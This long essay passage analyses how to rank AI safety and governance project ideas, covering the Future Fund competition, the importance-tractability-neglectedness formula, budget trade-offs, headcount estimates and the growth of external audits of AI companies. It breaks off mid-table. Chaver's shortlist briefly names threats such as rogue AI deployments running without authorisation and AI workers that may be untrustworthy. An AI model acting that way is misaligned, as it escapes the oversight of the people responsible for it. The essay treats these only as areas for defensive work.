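Unlike policy ideas, which need a government, project ideas need only a founder and some money. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 with a public list of projects it wanted people to start. *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (2022) offered $5,000 for each new idea the fund added to its list. Nearly 1,000 entries arrived, and Beckstead (2022) announced six winners in *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*. One reader calculated that none of the winning ideas posted on the public forum were among the 75 entries with the most votes there. No one has tested the judges' or the voters' choices against results.

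By the end of June 2022, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its open call had drawn more than 1,700 applications, and it funded 69 of them. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) thought the ideas list had played a major role in shaping Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects experts' views in many academic fields, a forecasting project by the company Good Judgment, and a couple of others. That is about four of the 69, or 6%, which they said was roughly what they had expected.

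They had hoped for more founders from outside their own circles. A commenter objected that the call had been open for only three weeks, hardly long enough for someone with a full-time job to prepare a serious plan. The deadline may therefore explain the poor response better than the list does.

These grades came four months after the launch and mostly describe applications and grants. The fund planned a more systematic review of part of its grantmaking in October, but FTX went bankrupt in November and the fund's staff resigned. One of the competition's runners-up had proposed paying people to evaluate old grants, an idea that received an honourable mention and $1,000.

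Austin Chen revived the format in June with *sixteen schemes for ai safety* (Chen 2026), explicitly modelled on the Future Fund's lists. The schemes include a shared hiring service, a research journal, a union for employees of AI companies and a public evaluator of AI safety charities. Chen wrote that some were very likely good and others "completely harebrained", but declined to say which. This may encourage readers to think for themselves, but it also means that no later success or failure can count for or against Chen's judgement.

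*sixteen schemes for ai safety* also invited readers to join Surplus, a software incubator that has since opened. Half a year is too short to judge any project that grew out of the list. Chen thinks that ideas are easy to come by and that execution determines whether a project succeeds. If so, a project's failure may reflect its founder more than the idea.

### Credit, luck and forgotten lists

An item can succeed for reasons unrelated to the list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The board reinstated him 11 days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal strengthened support in both parties for chip controls. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove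 a different chip bill from the annual defence package.

The earlier papers may still have mattered, because they gave lawmakers in a hurry a worked-out method. Suppose compulsory chip tracking had a 40% chance of passing by the end of 2026 without those papers and a 50% chance with them. If tracking does 100 units of good, the papers deserve credit for an expected 10 units, even if the law passes. This credit is hard to estimate in practice because nobody recorded either probability in 2024.

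The policies Muehlhauser left off his list offer a rough comparison. They included export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which already existed and about which he had mixed feelings. Two of the three bills attached to the 2026 defence package would tighten those controls, so at least one policy he omitted has advanced as far as anything on the list. This suggests that political demand mattered more than being on the list. But it is weak evidence against his judgement, because he chose ideas for their benefits and not for their chances of passing.

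People also tend to remember the lists that succeeded. Suppose 50 people each publish a list of 12 ideas, and every idea has a 1 in 20 chance of adoption whether or not anyone lists it. About 30 of the 600 ideas will be adopted, and about 23 of the 50 lists will contain at least one of them. If people forget the other 27 lists, the remaining 23 will look like the work of people with foresight.

### What to write down in advance

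A compiler can make later grading possible by adding a few lines to each entry. An invented entry for chip location might read:

- **Owner:** a named nonprofit, with two engineers assigned to the work.
- **Date:** 31 December 2028.
- **Adoption test:** at least half of the advanced chips that one manufacturer sold abroad that year answer location checks every week.
- **Effect test:** a test team moves 20 chips to secret locations, and the system flags at least 18 within a month.
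- **Forecasts:** a 30% chance of passing the adoption test with the project and 20% without it, and a 60% chance of passing the effect test if the system is adopted.

The two tests assess adoption and protection separately. If the 60% figure applies with or without the project, the project raises the chance of a widely used, working system by (0.30 − 0.20) × 0.60, or six percentage points. A funder can compare that gain with the project's cost, and a critic can dispute any of the numbers used to calculate it.

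The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If the nonprofit carries out the project, the 30% forecast scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if the system passes the adoption test and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single result proves little, but an average over several dozen entries would begin to show whether a compiler's confidence is informative. Someone other than the owner should decide whether each test was passed.

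The forecast of what would happen without the project is much harder to check, because only one of the two outcomes can be observed. In a comment on the update by Beckstead and colleagues, Parker Whitfill suggested making some funding decisions at random, or comparing projects just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. Either method requires someone to assess both the funded and the rejected projects years later. A funder with hundreds of applications could do this, but the compiler of a list of twelve would have too few cases to learn much.

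## Importance, tractability, neglectedness and cost

A score for an action is only useful if it estimates something a funder cares about. That is usually the good done by the next dollar, which evaluators usually estimate by splitting it into importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the funder Coefficient Giving devised this approach. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, then developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute.

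The framework began as a set of loose questions. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes how the organisation replaced its qualitative score for tractability with the percentage of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources spent on it. A doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the harm where progress is easy, but only 1% where it is slow.

### Deriving the formula

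Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Future of Humanity Institute, set out the precise version in a 2016 talk that compared doing good to mining for gold. Let V be the good done, S the share of the problem solved and R the resources already going into it. The value of a little more work is dV/dR, and multiplying and dividing by the same terms leaves it unchanged:

**dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (dS ÷ (dR/R)) × (1/R)**

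In words, the good done per extra dollar is importance (the good done per share of the problem solved) times tractability (the share solved per proportional increase in resources) times neglectedness (the proportional increase in resources per extra dollar). The units cancel as the symbols do, since good per percentage point, times percentage points per 1% increase, times 1% increases per dollar, leaves good per dollar. Cotton-Barratt preferred "uncrowdedness" to "neglectedness" because people sometimes call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more resources.

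Suppose that ending the theft of model weights would do 10,000 units of good, that the world spends $20 million a year to prevent it, and that doubling that spending would solve 10% of the problem.

- Importance is 10,000 ÷ 100, or 100 units per percentage point solved.
- Tractability is about 0.1 percentage points for each 1% increase in spending.
- Neglectedness is 0.5% per $100,000, since $100,000 is 0.5% of $20 million.
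- The product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 units of good per $100,000.

A second problem is half as important and equally tractable, but the world spends only $2 million on it. The same $100,000 increases that spending by 5% and does 50 × 0.1 × 5 = 25 units of good, so the next grant is better spent on the less important problem.

The 0.1 figure is too low if returns diminish, because the first dollars of a doubling do more than the last. If progress follows the logarithm of spending, a 1% increase in spending raises the share of the problem solved by about 0.14 percentage points. This correction is the same for every problem, so it doesn't change the ranking.

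Two years before the talk, Cotton-Barratt had reached nearly the same formula in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), by asking whether to spend a dollar on research now or a year later. He assumed that if funders have spent z so far, the next dollar adds k/z to the chance of a solution this year. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, the dollar is worth kB/z, where B measures importance, k tractability and 1/z neglectedness. Waiting earns a year's interest, so a sole funder should keep spending until kB/z falls to the interest rate. He hadn't set out to reproduce the three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they are robust. This evidence is fairly weak, because the assumption that each dollar adds k/z already contains the neglectedness term.

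Cotton-Barratt tried a version of the formula on nuclear fusion, assuming in round numbers that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times today's total. The return is (1,000 ÷ 5) × (0.5 ÷ ln 100), or about $22 for every dollar. If the same 50% chance required 10,000 times today's total, the return would be about $11. A hundredfold error in the difficulty therefore only halves the estimate, while a hundredfold error in the benefit changes it by a factor of 100. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, as long as the problem is soluble and might turn out to be easy. That condition excludes many AI governance proposals, such as a treaty that a necessary government will never sign.

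### Three premises and some hard cases

The formula is an identity, so it needs no assumptions. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that it makes a substantive claim only when someone adds the assumption that importance and tractability stay constant as spending grows. Progress then follows the logarithm of total resources. People nearly always add something like this, because nobody can measure the three factors directly for most problems. They assume that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, that they can judge each factor separately, and that partial work on a problem brings partial benefits.

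The evidence for diminishing returns is good, at least for research. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially, as would be expected if returns were logarithmic. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy reviewed work on computer chips, agriculture, health and other fields, and found considerable consensus that steady research effort doesn't sustain a steady pace of improvement. The review supports diminishing returns in general but doesn't show that they are logarithmic.

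Returns seem to diminish more slowly in young fields than the logarithmic law predicts. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tested the law on 19th-century mathematics and physics. It held except in the early phases of each discipline, when output followed something closer to a square root. If two problems are otherwise alike and one has a hundredth of the funding, the next dollar does 100 times as much good there under logarithmic returns, but only 10 times as much under square-root returns. Because AI security is a young field, a ranking that assumes logarithmic returns may overweight neglectedness. However, the historical data measure progress by counting leading contributors, and Cotton-Barratt doubts how well that count tracks progress.

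Some work hardly has diminishing returns. Installing location software on the ten-thousandth chip costs about as much as installing it on the hundredth. Past spending then has no effect on the value of the next dollar until the job is finished, so it would be a mistake to rank the action lower because others already fund it.

Judging the factors separately fails most often because people change the definition of the problem from one factor to the next. Suppose preventing all theft of model weights is worth 1,000 units, and tamper-proof hardware could prevent at most 5% of it. If a compiler uses the importance of all weight theft but counts only the $2 million spent on hardware, the result is 20 times too high, because the importance should be 50. For this reason, 80,000 Hours advises scoring importance and neglectedness as a pair. It also warns that narrow problems tend to rank above broad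 ones (malaria looks more pressing than global health), so a compiler who wants a particular result can move a problem up or down by defining it more narrowly or broadly.

The premise about partial work doesn't hold for a security measure that is worthless until complete. For example, a data centre might have ten routes by which an intruder could copy the weights, each costing $1 million to close. If the operator has closed four, doubling the spending to $8 million closes eight but doesn't stop an intruder who can use either of the other two, so tractability, measured by a doubling, is zero. Another $2 million closes those two and stops the intruder. An assessment should therefore treat closing the remaining six routes as a single action that costs $6 million and delivers the whole benefit.

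This case is easier to fit into the formula when the operator doesn't know how many routes there are. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem as unsolved until spending reaches some threshold, and completely solved from then on. Suppose the operator knows only that the threshold lies between $4 million and $400 million, with every doubling in that range equally likely to reach it. The next doubling then has a chance of ln 2 ÷ ln 100, or 15%, of solving the problem. 80,000 Hours scores a 15% chance of a complete solution the same as a guaranteed 15% reduction in the problem, so expected returns are logarithmic again even though actual returns are all or nothing. Once engineers have counted the routes, the operator should use the count instead of the 15%.

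Few measures are this all-or-nothing, because attackers differ in capability. Closing four routes stops the thieves who know only those four, which is why RAND's work on model weights uses graded security levels. But an almost complete defence may be worth very little against the most capable states.

A law that needs a threshold of votes is harder still, since each step towards it can be worth more than the one before. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and a 55th supporter achieves nothing if the count stops there. Suppose the chance of passing a law depends on the total spent campaigning for it as follows:

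| Total spent | Chance of passing | Gain per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2% | |
| $2 million | 5% | 3 points |
| $4 million | 30% | 12.5 points |
| $8 million | 60% | 7.5 points |
| $16 million | 64% | 0.5 points |

On these numbers, it is better to bring the campaign's funding to at least $4 million or not fund it at all. A funder who judged it by its first doubling would give up just before more money began to have an effect, and one who joined at $8 million because of its record would waste nearly all their money. A failed campaign may still produce something useful, such as a draft that lawmakers can use later, as they did with the Chip Security Act.

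Thresholds may partly explain why eight important areas in *Expert Survey* looked intractable with $10 million. All eight involve either heavy security engineering, such as managing the cryptographic keys that protect weights, or a deep understanding of how models work internally. A low rating could mean that $10 million would buy slow, steady progress, or that it would buy nothing until someone added another $90 million. The ratings don't distinguish between these cases, which a funder with $100 million should treat very differently.

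The three factors may be unnecessary for a well-specified action. Anyone who can estimate what a $300,000 incident playbook would prevent can divide that benefit by the cost, without estimating the size of the whole incident-response problem or who else is spending money on it. 80,000 Hours recommends direct cost-effectiveness estimates where the data exist and reserves the factors for political advocacy, original research and other work with little track record. Most AI governance work is of this kind. The factors also cover only the choice of problem. In his talk, Cotton-Barratt multiplied the value of an area by the quality of the intervention and the quality of the team, so a mediocre team can cancel the benefit of choosing a good area.

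### Why multiplying ratings gives a different answer

The formula multiplies quantities. Most surveys multiply ratings from 1 to 5, which is a different calculation and can give a different order.

One problem with a five-point scale is that two ratings can differ by a factor of five at most, while the quantities being rated can differ by much more. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending on factory farming at under $100 million, a ratio of at least 3,000. Data that Cotton-Barratt showed in his talk spanned a factor of about 10,000 in cost-effectiveness among health programmes in poor countries alone.

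People stretch the scale in their heads to cope with such differences, and a 4 often means many times as much as a 3. The ratings then behave like logarithms, which a compiler should add. Suppose each extra point stands for ten times as much:

| | Importance | Tractability | Ratings multiplied | Quantities multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 |
| Action B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

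Multiplying the ratings ranks B first, although A does ten times as much good. Adding them gives 6 for A and 5 for B, which is the right order. Multiplication favours actions with balanced ratings over those that are exceptional in one respect, and the formula doesn't justify that preference.

80,000 Hours avoids this by using a logarithmic scale. Two points represent a tenfold difference on each criterion, and users add the scores. A problem that scores two points lower on importance but four points higher on neglectedness therefore scores two points higher overall, which makes it ten times as good. The organisation is reasonably confident in a lead of four points, a factor of 100, and treats a lead of three or less as a close call. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the true gap is that large.

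The ratings in *Expert Survey* record agreement with a statement, so they don't directly measure the size of a benefit. Someone can strongly agree that a modest benefit is significant, but only weakly agree that an enormous but doubtful one is. The tractability rating also depends partly on how much others have already spent, so a funder who multiplied it by a separate neglectedness rating would count neglectedness twice.

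### Four kinds of cost

"Per dollar" is a simplification. A single effort score, like the one Gekker and colleagues used, covers more than money, but it doesn't show which resource an action uses, and different people are short of different resources.

Money is the easiest resource to count, and a funder can save it for next year. Skilled time means the working weeks of people able to do the job. It can't be saved, and Cotton-Barratt notes that labour is less flexible than money. Political capital is the goodwill and credibility that someone uses up by asking others to back an unpopular or risky step. Attention is the hours that ministers, legislators or company heads spend on a matter, and more funding can't add to those hours.

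An action can require little of one of these resources and a lot of another. The entries below are rough judgements about four proposals from published lists.

| Action | Money | Skilled time | Political capital | Decision-makers' attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption for safety work | Low | Low | High | High |
| Confidential computing for model weights | High | High | Low | Low |
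| Weight-theft exercise for chief executives | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Open hub of security resources | Low | Medium | Low | Low |

The antitrust exemption might be the cheapest action on the list for a philanthropist to fund, since a few lawyers could draft it in a month, but it would probably be one of the most politically difficult for the legislator who has to sponsor it.

When a skilled person takes on a task, we lose whatever they would otherwise have done. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with Hermione from Harry Potter, who is better than the others at research, potions and wand work. She should still leave the potions to Harry, who is tolerable at them, because nobody else can do the research. Suppose a security engineer could do 10 units of good in a week spent on a playbook or 30 in a week of hardware design, while a lawyer could do 8 on the playbook and none on the hardware.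 The lawyer should write the playbook, even though the engineer would write a better one.

When actions use several limited resources, the useful ratio is value per unit of whichever resource runs out first. Suppose a group has $10 million and can expect two days of a minister's time. A new reporting law is worth 20 units, costs $200,000 and takes both days. A trial of security inspections is worth 12 units, costs $2 million and takes half a day. The law yields 100 units per $1 million and the trial yields 6, but the law yields only 10 units per day of the minister's time, while the trial yields 24. If the group has four projects like the trial, it can do them all for $8 million and gain 48 units. Choosing the law instead would gain 20 units, use all of the minister's time and leave $9.8 million unspent.

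### Ranking under a budget

Even with a single currency, sorting actions by value per unit of cost can produce a bad result. Suppose a funder has a budget of 10. One action costs 1 and does 3 units of good, a ratio of 3. Another costs 10 and does 20 units of good, a ratio of 2. Funding the action with the higher ratio first leaves 9, which isn't enough for the other, so the funder achieves 3 units of good instead of 20.

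Whether ranking by ratio fails here depends on what else the remaining 9 could buy. If there were nine more actions like the cheap one, the funder could take all ten and gain 30, and ranking by ratio would have been correct. Ranking by ratio works well when every action is small compared with the budget, or when the funder can pay for part of an action and get part of its value. It fails when actions are large and indivisible, as the hard cases above tend to be.

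Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. A simple safeguard is to select actions in order of ratio until one doesn't fit the budget, then compare their total value with that of the best single action the budget could cover. The better of the two always achieves at least half the value of the best possible selection. In the example, this method selects the larger action.

A funder in this position should also look for one more unit of money, perhaps from a partner. A budget of 11 would cover both actions and raise the total gain from 20 to 23.

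In Cotton-Barratt's mining comparison, one site has a little gold that is very easy to dig out, and another has a lot that takes more work. The first miner should go to the easy site and the next ten to the large one. Similarly, an adviser to a small donor and an adviser to a government could rank the same actions in opposite orders and both be right. Unless a ranking states the budget it assumes, readers have to guess whether it is meant for a small donor or a government.

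Adding a budget would not be enough to fix the cost-effectiveness ranking by Gekker and colleagues, because its scores also depend on how many similar projects already exist, and the funder doesn't pay for those projects. To choose a set of actions that fits the budget, the funder would need the effort scores on their own.

### Cheap actions as tests

A cheap action that does little good directly can still rank high if its result would change the decision about an expensive one. Suppose a permanent exchange for incident reports would cost $10 million. There is a 30% chance that AI companies would send it useful reports, in which case it would do 50 units of good. Otherwise it would do none. The funder has $11 million, and other projects reliably do 2 units of good per $1 million.

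Without more information, the exchange is a poor choice. Its expected value is 0.3 × 50 = 15, and spending the remaining $1 million elsewhere adds 2, which totals 17. Spending the whole budget on the other projects yields 22.

Now suppose a three-month trial with three companies would cost $1 million and show for certain whether the exchange would work. If it would work, the funder builds it and gains 50. If not, the remaining $10 million goes to the other projects and yields 20. The expected value is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29. The trial prevents no harm itself, but it raises the expected total by 7 units, more than three times what the same $1 million would yield in the other projects.

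The trial is worth its cost only when the funder is unsure whether to build the exchange. With these numbers, it is worth funding if the exchange has between about a 7% and a 90% chance of working. Below that range the funder should skip both the trial and the exchange, and above it the funder should build the exchange without a trial. A trial is also wasted if its sponsor would go ahead with the larger project whatever the result, which is common when an organisation has already announced that project.

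A trial's accuracy matters as much as its price. Suppose the trial always succeeds when the exchange would work, but also succeeds half the time when it wouldn't. The expected value of the plan falls to 15 + 0.35 × 20 = 22, the same as the funder could have had without the trial. Such errors are likely because companies that volunteer for a trial are probably the ones most willing to share, and they may take more care over their reports while a funder is watching. Including one reluctant company would take more persuasion but make the trial much more informative.

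80,000 Hours recommends trying neglected problems because one that nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think. Cotton-Barratt's talk adds a limit to that argument. If a few rare actions account for most of the value, trying a handful of cheap ones and keeping the best will probably miss them, and the results will often be too hard to measure to compare fairly. Cheap tests are more useful when a funder is already considering a particular expensive action and knows which result would stop the project.

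## How neglectedness is measured and when it misleads

Neglectedness is hard to measure, even though it looks like the easiest of the three factors, because nobody keeps a count of the people or dollars already at work. Lloyd, in *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen elsewhere*, looked for a database of how many people work on each proposed intervention, and for how much of their time, and couldn't find one. People who compile rankings therefore make their own estimates, usually in a hurry.

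### Counting people

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver estimated how many people work on each part of information security that matters for transformative AI. She listed the organisations in each area and estimated how many people at each one contributed to relevant projects. Chaver works for Coefficient Giving, but the post gives her own opinions. Her shortlist has five problems, and the table splits the first, securing models, into theft and sabotage.

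| Problem | Example of the work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Securing models against theft | Building to RAND's highest security level | 30–40 |
| Securing models against sabotage | Filtering training data and tracing its origin | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use a model | Identity checks and licences for users | 2–10 |
| Verifying what computing power is used for | Checks on training runs in data centres | 20–30 |
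| Using AI workers that may be untrustworthy | Detailed permissions for AI agents | 5–15 |
| Stopping rogue deployments, in which an AI runs without authorisation | Monitoring traffic that leaves a company's network | 1–5 |

The ranges add up to between 88 and 150 people, which fits Chaver's overall estimate of about 120. She put their combined working time at perhaps 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, so the average contributor spends between a third and a half of a working week on these problems. Head counts can therefore mislead when comparing areas, because twenty people working a quarter of the time put in only half as many hours as ten working full time.

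Chaver left red-teaming, tests of models' hacking abilities and the protection of critical infrastructure off the shortlist. She considered them important but relatively well supplied with money, talent and attention. Critical infrastructure alone had an estimated 150 to 200 contributors. She also left out recognising attacks in the wild and setting up ways to report them, although only 5 to 10 people worked on this. She expected the broader category, responding to AI's hacking abilities, to attract more money from the American government and OpenAI.

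She called her investigation relatively shallow and thought she had probably missed independent and unpublished work. She also listed several reasons to doubt the conclusion, none of which a more accurate head count would address. A superintelligent AI might get past any security measure, the problems might be intractable because of cost or because people can be talked into breaking rules, and other fields might be smaller and just as important. Better security could also increase other risks, such as concentration of power or a pre-emptive strike by a rival state.

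### Counting organisations, money and missing documents

*AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (Dickens, 2025), written for the think tank Rethink Priorities, reviews 34 areas and identifies 77 organisations. Its best-known figure is that implementation work receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Implementation here means turning research into legal clauses, briefing policymakers and communicating with the public, while research includes technical and policy work.

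The figure is weaker than it looks. It is a quick estimate in an executive summary that Rethink Priorities prepared. In the main text, Dickens writes that he did not seriously try to estimate how work is split between research and policy or advocacy, though he thought research received far more. He had three months and no background in policy. Before looking for projects, he narrowed the review to two subjects: advocacy about extinction risk from AI, and making transformative AI go well for animals. He chose advocacy partly because he already believed it was neglected, so his recommendations are not independent evidence that it is.

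Dickens also cites a count by Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Green-Lowe went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in American AI governance, but only 55.75 advocates. The ratio is 3.6 to 1, which he rounded down to "at least 3". His count doesn't contradict the 10% figure, because he counted people and left out technical research, which receives much of the money.

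He published his exclusions, so readers can test the ratio. He left out his own organisation's ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out 64 researchers at three British organisations whose work seemed relevant to American policy, and adding them instead would raise it to 4.8. Researchers outnumber advocates by more than three to one in every version, so the direction of the finding is fairly secure, even though he had an obvious interest in showing that advocacy was underfunded.

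Green-Lowe also listed eleven policies that had no sponsor:

- a clause committing AI companies to share windfall profits
- an antitrust waiver for safety talks
- strict liability for harm caused by AI
- easier visas for AI researchers
- compulsory insurance
- public grants for safety research
- an international crisis hotline
- monitoring of large computing clusters
- a ban or boycott of autonomous weapons
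- tools for holding companies to industry standards
- guaranteed access to models for outside researchers.

For most of these proposals, Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had drafted text that a legislature, regulator or company could adopt. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed the windfall clause in 2020, but he knew of no sample wording for a company's charter. A missing document is a better sign of neglect than a low head count, because anyone can check whether it exists and the next person can see what needs to be written.

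Counts can also make a field look busier than it is. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, describes senior colleagues who called a particular institution "already covered". Sometimes this meant that one person had given one talk there in 2023. The essay's author would benefit from more funding for such visits, but the warning applies to any list of organisations, because a list doesn't show how much work each one does.

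### From few people to more good

The usual argument is that few people work on a problem, so the next person will do more good there than in a crowded field. It needs several premises:

1. The count includes everyone doing the work, and covers the same problem as the estimate of the benefit.
2. The field will still be short of people when the work takes effect.
3. Each extra person adds less than the one before.
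4. The neglected problem is about as important and tractable as the crowded one.
5. The work lacks people, and not something else, such as permission or data.

If all five hold, the estimated difference between two fields can be very large. Suppose that returns are logarithmic and that stopping rogue deployments is as important and tractable as protecting critical infrastructure. On Chaver's figures, the next person would do between 30 times (150 ÷ 5) and 200 times (200 ÷ 1) as much good working on rogue deployments as on critical infrastructure. Such a wide range is a reason for caution. When a field has only a handful of people, overlooking two or three of them changes the estimate more than most disagreements about importance would.

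The claim that each extra person adds less is doubtful for advocacy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that policymakers rarely act on a problem until several independent people have raised it, so funders should stop treating duplication as a reason to reject governance projects. If so, a single visit to a policymaker might achieve nothing, and a neglected institution would be a poor choice for someone who can make only one visit.

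Green-Lowe's case for advocates depends on his claim that governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value grows with the number of advocates. With about 56 advocates, another researcher does more good than another advocate only if the research makes all of them at least 1.8% more effective (1 ÷ 56). A draft bill that every advocate used could easily do that, but an abstract paper that none of them read would not, even if few people worked on the subject.

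When people compare areas by neglectedness, the premise they most often leave unstated is that the areas are equally important and tractable. Arguing for work on AI and animals, Dickens supposes a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human values would still be bad for animals, and notes that the area receives much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. He suggests that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the money invested, which would make the animal work better at the margin. But the comparison also requires judging how bad that outcome would be next to human extinction and how much a dollar would reduce each risk, neither of which can be found by counting.

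Adding people also doesn't help if they lack what the work requires. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that safety advocates have too few ways to change politicians' priorities, and that the public support they find in polls is not the vocal, lasting kind that politicians respond to. If Leicht is right, doubling the number of people who brief Congress would achieve little until voters cared more, so the shortage of advocates would be a misleading guide to where the next person should work.

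### Why nobody is doing it

An action may be neglected because people overlooked it, it is very hard, it would do harm, or it is someone else's job. Only the first is a clear reason to start. To help tell these apart, whoever compiles the ranking can ask several people who know the area and could have done the work themselves, "If a competent team offered to do this next month, at no cost to you, would you want them to?"

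| Typical answer | Likely reason for neglect | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, I just never got round to it | Overlooked | Search once more for earlier attempts, then start |
| Yes, but they would get stuck | Very hard | Find out where the last attempt stopped and whether that obstacle remains |
| No, I'd rather they didn't | Possibly harmful | Understand the objection before anyone begins |
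| It would only work if the company or government did it | Someone else's job | Offer that body a draft, evidence or staff |

Some people will answer that they don't mind either way, which suggests that the action isn't worth much.

Protecting model weights from the most capable states is neglected mainly because it is hard. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that reaching the highest security level could take five years of research and development, and that companies had little incentive to pay for it. Adding one more engineer won't solve either problem. A funder would need to find out which parts of the work can begin early, or who could be made to pay for it.

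AI companies have to do much of the work on rogue deployments themselves, because only they can monitor their own networks. Outsiders can still write a response playbook or test a monitoring tool. The small number of people working on this outside the companies may therefore be about right for some tasks and far too small for others.

Green-Lowe's list shows why we need to ask separately whether a policy could do harm. Easier visas might widen America's lead in AI and so reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but they might also help foreign spies. One reader who skimmed the list thought only four of the eleven policies were clearly good, and considered one of those, the windfall clause, a low priority. The reader, who claimed no expertise in policy, added that a healthy process should discard many proposals before anyone drafts them. Green-Lowe agreed that ideas should outnumber drafts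 by five or ten to one, but objected to people spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas as on drafting.

The answers need checking against the interests of the people who give them. An AI company may call an audit harmful because it expects an embarrassing result, and a researcher may call advocacy hopeless because they don't want to do it. Answers from people with nothing to gain or lose from the action deserve more weight. Where informed people still disagree, as they do about whether advocacy tends to backfire, the action belongs in the "possibly harmful" row until someone has examined the objection.

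### Neglect now and neglect later

An action's neglectedness depends on how many people and how much money will be devoted to the problem when the action takes effect. Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that annual giving will likely rise between 2025 and 2026 from $400 million to $1 billion at Coefficient Giving, from $60 million to $350 million at Longview Philanthropy, and from nothing to $250 million at the OpenAI Foundation. These are best guesses and may count some grants twice. Taken at face value, the three funders' combined giving would rise from $460 million to $1.6 billion. If the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total, it would be worth 29% as much in 2026 as in 2025.

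Funding won't grow equally in every area, so growth can also change how the areas rank. Suppose area A receives $2 million a year and area B $5 million, and they are equally important and tractable. The next dollar does two and a half times as much good in A as in B. If A's funding is about to rise to $20 million while B's stays the same, a project that matures after the rise will do four times as much good per dollar in B as in A.

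Nobody knows these future budgets, but some evidence can help predict them. Work that customers will pay for tends to attract companies, and Chaver found various start-ups working on the security of AI-written code. She thought people outside the AI safety community were very unlikely to work on defences against rogue AI. Someone compiling a ranking can also look for laws with a start date, funds that have announced a subject, and official deadlines. Promises are weaker evidence because some are not kept.

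Work that others will eventually do can still be worth doing now. Suppose a security tool would prevent 5 units of harm a year for ten years. If nobody else would build it, building it prevents 50 units of harm. If another group would build it two years later anyway, building it now prevents only 10 more units, from the two years gained. The benefit might be higher if the early version set a standard that later developers followed, or lower if they had to replace a bad standard.

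The scarce resource can also change. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people can find and vet projects for them. The post advertises jobs at Coefficient Giving, so it may overstate the shortage. Still, an area could look crowded when measured in dollars while having too few people who can spend the money well.

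### Outside audits of AI companies

Whether an action is neglected can change quickly, as outside audits show. Experts surveyed in late 2024 rated audits before a model's release highly. Very little of that work was happening at the time, although this depended on what counted as an audit. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside groups had tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. However, they did not check how the company trained the models, used them internally or responded to warnings. The nonprofit evaluator METR rejected the word "audit" for its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that this work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements and provided no meaningful oversight.

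Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* reported in December 2024 that no American rule required AI companies to run safety tests or submit to them. Companies had promised external security testing in voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. Shortly before a new president took office, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

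External assessment of AI companies expanded during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in February and March for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

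Persuading a leading AI company to give outside evaluators access is therefore much less neglected than it was in 2024. Funding for evaluators is no longer the obvious gap either, since METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The terms on which evaluators work remain more neglected.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Auditors due by 31 December |
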